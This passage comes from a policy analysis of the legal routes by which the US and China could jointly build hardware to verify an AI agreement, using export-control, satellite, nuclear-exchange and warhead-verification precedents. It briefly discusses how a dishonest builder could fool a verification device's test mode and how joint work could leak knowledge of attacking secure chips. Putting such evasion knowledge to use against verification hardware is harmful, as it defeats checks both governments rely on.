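2. *What people may share.* They may share specifications, code, circuit files and hardware for the verification feature, including its encryption. The layout of the surrounding AI chip, methods for manufacturing chips and general-purpose hacking tools still need a licence.
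3. *Who may receive it.* Both governments keep a list of approved laboratories and engineers, and either may refuse a name. An organisation on the Entity List qualifies only if BIS approves it individually.
4. *What recipients may do.* They may design, test, repair and inspect the device, and may destroy units to examine them. They may not use what they learn in other products.
5. *Corrections.* Approval of a design also covers later versions that only repair faults.
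6. *Records.* Each laboratory accounts for every unit, including destroyed ones, and logs who received each file.
7. *Ending the exception.* If either government withdraws, engineers have 90 days to finish repairs to devices already in use.

The second provision covers development, unlike the existing exemptions for inspectors, which would let inspectors use a finished device but wouldn't let engineers from the two countries create one together. It would suit Design B well. For Design A, it would exempt the signing block from licensing, but the AI chip's layout would still need a licence.

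The fourth provision would be as hard to enforce as a similar condition in an ordinary technology licence.

### Which limits BIS could change

BIS could write most of this exception itself, in consultation with other departments, by issuing a rule like the January 2026 one on AI chips. Other limits are outside its control.

| Limit | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| The items and recipients that GOV covers | BIS, by rule |
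| The bar on using GOV's inspection parts for AI-chip items | BIS, by rule |
| Controls on US persons and on supercomputer uses | BIS, by rule, except where a statute requires them |
| A partner's place on the Entity List | The interdepartmental committee, by unanimous vote |
| The ITAR policy of denial for China | The State Department or the President, within the limits set by statute |
| Sharing classified information | The President, or the agency that produced it |
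| The 1989 suspension of arms exports to China | The President, by waiver, or Congress, by repeal |
| The limit on research by subsidised chipmakers | Congress, though the Commerce Department decides which technology it covers |

Annual spending laws could also determine which US agency runs the programme. Since 2011, Congress has used them to restrict bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Either body can proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The Energy Department would be a simpler choice because these restrictions do not apply to it.

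Congress could also narrow BIS's powers. If a statute banned the sale of certain AI chips to China, BIS could not exempt chips used for verification unless the statute allowed it.

The President could sign an executive agreement without a Senate vote, and BIS could then write the exception fairly quickly. A later President could undo both just as easily. A treaty would have a stronger political basis, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and they can attach conditions. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred samples collected in the United States from leaving the country for analysis, which explains the limit in part (d) of GOV. A similar condition for AI would stop Chinese inspectors from taking a suspicious device from an American data centre back to China. China would probably impose the same rule, so each side would need a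 laboratory in the other's country.

The Chinese government would also have to write its own exemptions from its controls on cryptography, data and technology exports.

### The Tiananmen sanctions and their waivers

After the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions, and Congress put them into law as section 902 of a 1990 foreign relations act. The sanctions included suspensions of export licences for items on the US Munitions List and for satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Later administrations eased some of the other sanctions, including those on nuclear cooperation (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

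The President can lift a suspension by reporting to Congress that China has made political reforms or that lifting it is in the US national interest. Presidents have used the national-interest ground for satellites. In September 1992, the White House (1992) waived the restrictions for six satellite projects in a message of a few lines, with a justification attached. President Clinton's *Message to the Congress on Satellite Exports to China* (1996) did the same for the Chinasat project. The Cox Committee, a special committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, counted 13 such decisions.

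Section 902 would not affect a verification device that stays under the EAR, because its arms-export provision covers only the munitions list. If military funding or classified advice brought Design B under the ITAR, the President would have to waive both section 902 and the State Department's policy of denial. The satellite waivers show that Presidents have been willing to do this for a specific project, at least when American companies stood to gain.

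### American satellites on Chinese rockets

American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets because the rockets were cheap. The danger was that Chinese engineers would learn about the satellites, or that American engineers would help improve the rockets, which share much of their technology with ballistic missiles.

The United States and China signed an agreement on technology safeguards in 1988 and replaced it in 1993. American satellites travelled to the launch site in sealed containers that Chinese officials could not open. American staff guarded the satellites day and night, and could tell the Chinese engineers only what they needed to know to attach them to the rocket. Monitors from the US Defense Department watched the preparations and attended technical meetings. After the US government moved many satellites from State Department to Commerce Department licensing in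 the 1990s, some launches went ahead without these monitors.

The most serious problems arose after launches failed. In January 1995, a Chinese rocket failed, destroying a satellite built by the American company Hughes, whose engineers helped investigate. A Commerce Department official had approved the release of their findings, but the State Department later treated the release as a violation. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty (Congressional Research Service 2003). A joint project should therefore get any permission it needs from the agency with legal authority over the item, because another agency's approval may not protect the project.

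The crash of a Loral satellite in February 1996 led to the other case. Investigators worried about the group's unauthorised report and about the satellite's encryption boards, which searchers never recovered from the wreckage. The National Security Agency judged that the loss did not endanger other satellites. Designers of a verification device should expect similar losses and give every unit its own private key, so that a missing unit can't be used to imitate the others.

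Congress set up the Cox Committee in June 1998, under Representative Christopher Cox, to investigate these transfers. The committee unanimously approved a classified report that December and published a declassified version in May 1999. It concluded that the technology China had acquired over 20 years, through satellite launches and other means, had harmed US national security. It also found that both companies had passed on information without the required licences and that their advice could make Chinese rockets more reliable.

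In October 1998, before the committee had finished, Congress passed a defence law that returned satellites to State Department licensing from 15 March 1999. The law also required a technology control plan and Defense Department monitors for launches in China, and a separate licence for any American who helped investigate a failed launch. Before each export, the President had to certify to Congress that it would not measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities.

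If Congress imposed the same system on verification chips, engineers would need a new licence whenever a unit failed, just when they most needed to talk. The agreement would have to cover failure investigations from the start, with monitors ready to join them.

Disputes about other subjects also interrupted the satellite trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department resumed reviewing satellite licences in November 2000, after China promised not to help other countries build certain missiles, but imposed new sanctions in September 2001. A law passed in 2013 bars satellite exports to China unless the President grants a waiver.

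### The nuclear laboratory exchange

The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also worked together in the 1990s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997 and promoted the exchange, describes its history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

Legal concerns have kept the United States from sharing even safety technology with China before. In the early 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists asked Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department refused because it believed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted, since the United States also benefits if nobody can set off a Chinese weapon without permission.

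The formal exchange began in July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Energy Department to arrange contacts on arms control and non-proliferation. Prindle (1998), who was project manager at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories involved, describes the exchange's rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Scientists met unofficially, without government officials in the room, but a group from six parts of the US government reviewed their plans and results. Each side paid its own costs and contributed its own equipment.

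The main project was a joint demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material, held at an institute near Beijing in June 1998. The Chinese side supplied the room, the nuclear material and the instruments that measured it. The Americans supplied security sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software. The partners could therefore test a complete system without either side handing over a sensitive design.

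Both governments limited the cooperation. Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with broad scientific research, but the State Department restricted the programme to safeguards and non-proliferation. A Chinese institute declined to join a study of seismic signals from mines because it feared the data would reveal the size of past Chinese nuclear tests. A Chinese AI company might similarly refuse to share power or network measurements for fear of what they would reveal.

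The exchange collapsed in 1999. The Cox Committee had widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories after a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had secret information about American warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. The US government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and prosecuted him for mishandling restricted files, but never charged him with giving anything to China.

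According to Hecker, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it recommended a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, including their benefits. A group of Stanford scholars found errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox report, but the exchange still ended.

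In 2004, the Chinese weapons laboratory was willing to resume cooperation if a senior American official stated in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Some civilian work continued, including a second demonstration near Beijing in 2005, but the direct link between the weapons laboratories never recovered.

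The two governments could better protect an AI verification programme by recording its legal basis and its benefits to each side while it is running. They could publish a short joint statement each year, before any scandal makes the wording controversial.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Arms-control researchers have already built the kind of device an AI agreement would need, one that confirms a fact about a secret object and reveals nothing else. Its protective part, called an information barrier, takes a detailed measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only whether the object passes.

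In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began planning a device to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. *AVNG*, a review by Smith and MacArthur (2019), explains that the United States paid for the device, also called AVNG, and that a Russian weapons laboratory built it and demonstrated it in 2009. The device tests whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is of weapons quality, and whether there is more than an agreed amount.

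Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005), in *Progress of the AVNG System*, describe how it works:

1. The operator places the container in a shielded room. The computer that takes the measurement physically disconnects itself from the computer that runs the display.
2. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container.
3. The measuring computer compares the results with the three limits and deletes the data.
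4. It reconnects to the display computer and passes on only the answers.

The Americans could not inspect a measurement of a real weapon component, so the designers added test containers of unclassified plutonium. When sensors detect the two grooves on the outside of a test container, the device switches to an open mode in which both sides can see all the data.

A dishonest builder could defeat this solution by making the device work properly only when it detects the grooves. A test mode for Design B would have the same weakness. The American verifier should therefore also be able to mix made-up workloads in with the real ones, without any mark the device could recognise.

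Secrecy determined how the two sides divided the work. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, explains that even after joint design, the country being inspected has to supply the equipment because it must satisfy its own safety and security rules. The Russians therefore built AVNG, while the Americans supplied measuring instruments and software and checked the results. The two sides avoided one difficult discussion by assuming from the start that all three properties were secret. Otherwise the Russians would have had to analyse what each measurement might reveal, and the Americans could not have taken part.

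Luke concludes that adversaries can design equipment together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The AVNG experts met twice a year, held monthly calls and exchanged emails freely, but Luke still thought they should have communicated more. The project took too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions, and many of its staff left before it was over. A licence to send encryption notes to China could take longer than the gap between two AVNG meetings.

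MacArthur (2011), an American physicist on the project, found in *Joint Development* that joint design had gone well but that true joint manufacture was difficult. When one side makes an instrument, the other can watch, build an identical one or choose parts at random for inspection. MacArthur also warned that joint design can create a false sense of security, because it helps show that a device could work but not that the particular unit in front of an inspector is working.

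Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway took a different approach. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the partners could not use any information that might help someone build a weapon. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes how they agreed on an unclassified design for an information barrier and each built a prototype. The barrier showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if it was absent or there was too little of it.

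They tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, on a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain sent the inspectors, so that no Norwegian needed to enter a real weapons site. The electronics used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, and inspectors could ask to swap modules and take them away for examination.

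The inspectors did less well in a 2010 exercise at a British weapons establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether someone might remove material by another route, or how well their seals would work. The governments suggested that treaty partners might exchange some secrets of this kind, such as details of a building's security, while still protecting weapon designs.

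Britain and the United States can cooperate much more closely because their 1958 defence agreement lets them exchange classified nuclear weapons information. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) credits the agreement with allowing in-depth joint research on sensitive verification problems.

The United States has no such agreement with China, so the British–Norwegian method fits a first version of Design B best. That method closely resembles building separately to one open specification. But a forbidden training run is much harder to define than plutonium, so the AI device would need more complicated software, which both sides would have to check.

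Luke argues that partners can design equipment together only for a narrow, agreed task, and that each country should do much of the general research alone until an agreement defines that task. He would probably advise against starting with a general-purpose device. His argument is a good reason to begin with something as simple as a signed count of active chips.

### The 2024 science agreement

The United States and China signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it on 13 December 2024 for five years from 27 August 2024. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reports that the new version covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies.

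Media in both countries say that exclusion covers AI. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* also mentions quantum computing, and *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), published in a Chinese state magazine, adds semiconductors. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement covers only government cooperation on basic research of mutual benefit, such as data from earthquake sensors.

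The agreement therefore can't be the basis for developing a verification chip. It might cover a purely mathematical study of signatures, if both governments accepted that as basic research. It doesn't stop the governments from signing a separate agreement on AI verification, or private engineers from publishing or doing other lawful work. But American officials who had just excluded AI from one agreement would need a clear reason to include it in another.

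### The case for and against an exception

Hecker makes the strongest case from experience for supervised cooperation. He argues that the laboratory contacts improved the security of China's nuclear material and helped bring the country into international non-proliferation work. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), American visitors also saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, and what they learned about the test tunnels later allowed more precise estimates of the power of Chinese weapons. The Americans lost most of this access when the exchange ended.

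Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, argued for restarting the nuclear security exchange with less sensitive work that both sides considered useful. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* supports the science agreement, crediting it with breakthroughs in health and environmental technology. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) accepts that the agreement has probably benefited China more over the years, but argues that the United States now has more to gain because China leads in several fields.

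The main authority on the other side is the Cox Committee, whose report documents how commercial cooperation helped China's rocket engineers even with safeguards in place. The State Department official who defended the 2024 science agreement also cited "significant concerns" about China's technology strategy, and the agreement's exclusion of critical technologies reflects those concerns. These critics and supporters were writing about satellites, nuclear security and general science, so their arguments apply to verification chips only by analogy.

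The satellite analogy supports part of the critics' case, because engineers who want a shared project to succeed tend to explain too much, and monitors cannot undo a disclosure. The nuclear espionage analogy is weaker, because Hecker's account gives no evidence that the stolen warhead information passed through the exchange. Hecker has an interest in defending a programme he helped create, but the Jeremiah panel also saw possible value in the contacts.

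A more specific worry is that joint work on verification chips could leak knowledge of how to protect and attack secure hardware. An enclosure that protects a log from a Chinese operator could also protect a Chinese military computer from American intelligence. Chinese engineers could learn from reports of flaws how to attack similar secure chips in American data centres, and American engineers could learn the same about Chinese ones. Keeping the AI chip's layout out of the exception would not remove this risk, because the sensitive knowledge is about the security device.

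The risk is lowest for signing protocols and other methods that experts already discuss in public, and highest for new tamper protection. Yet Aarne and Petrie see tamper protection as the strongest case for joint work. The two governments could limit what they reveal to each other by building the first enclosure from commercially available sensors and published techniques. If both sides' laboratories could break it, officials would have to decide whether a more secure enclosure was worth sharing the knowledge needed to build it.
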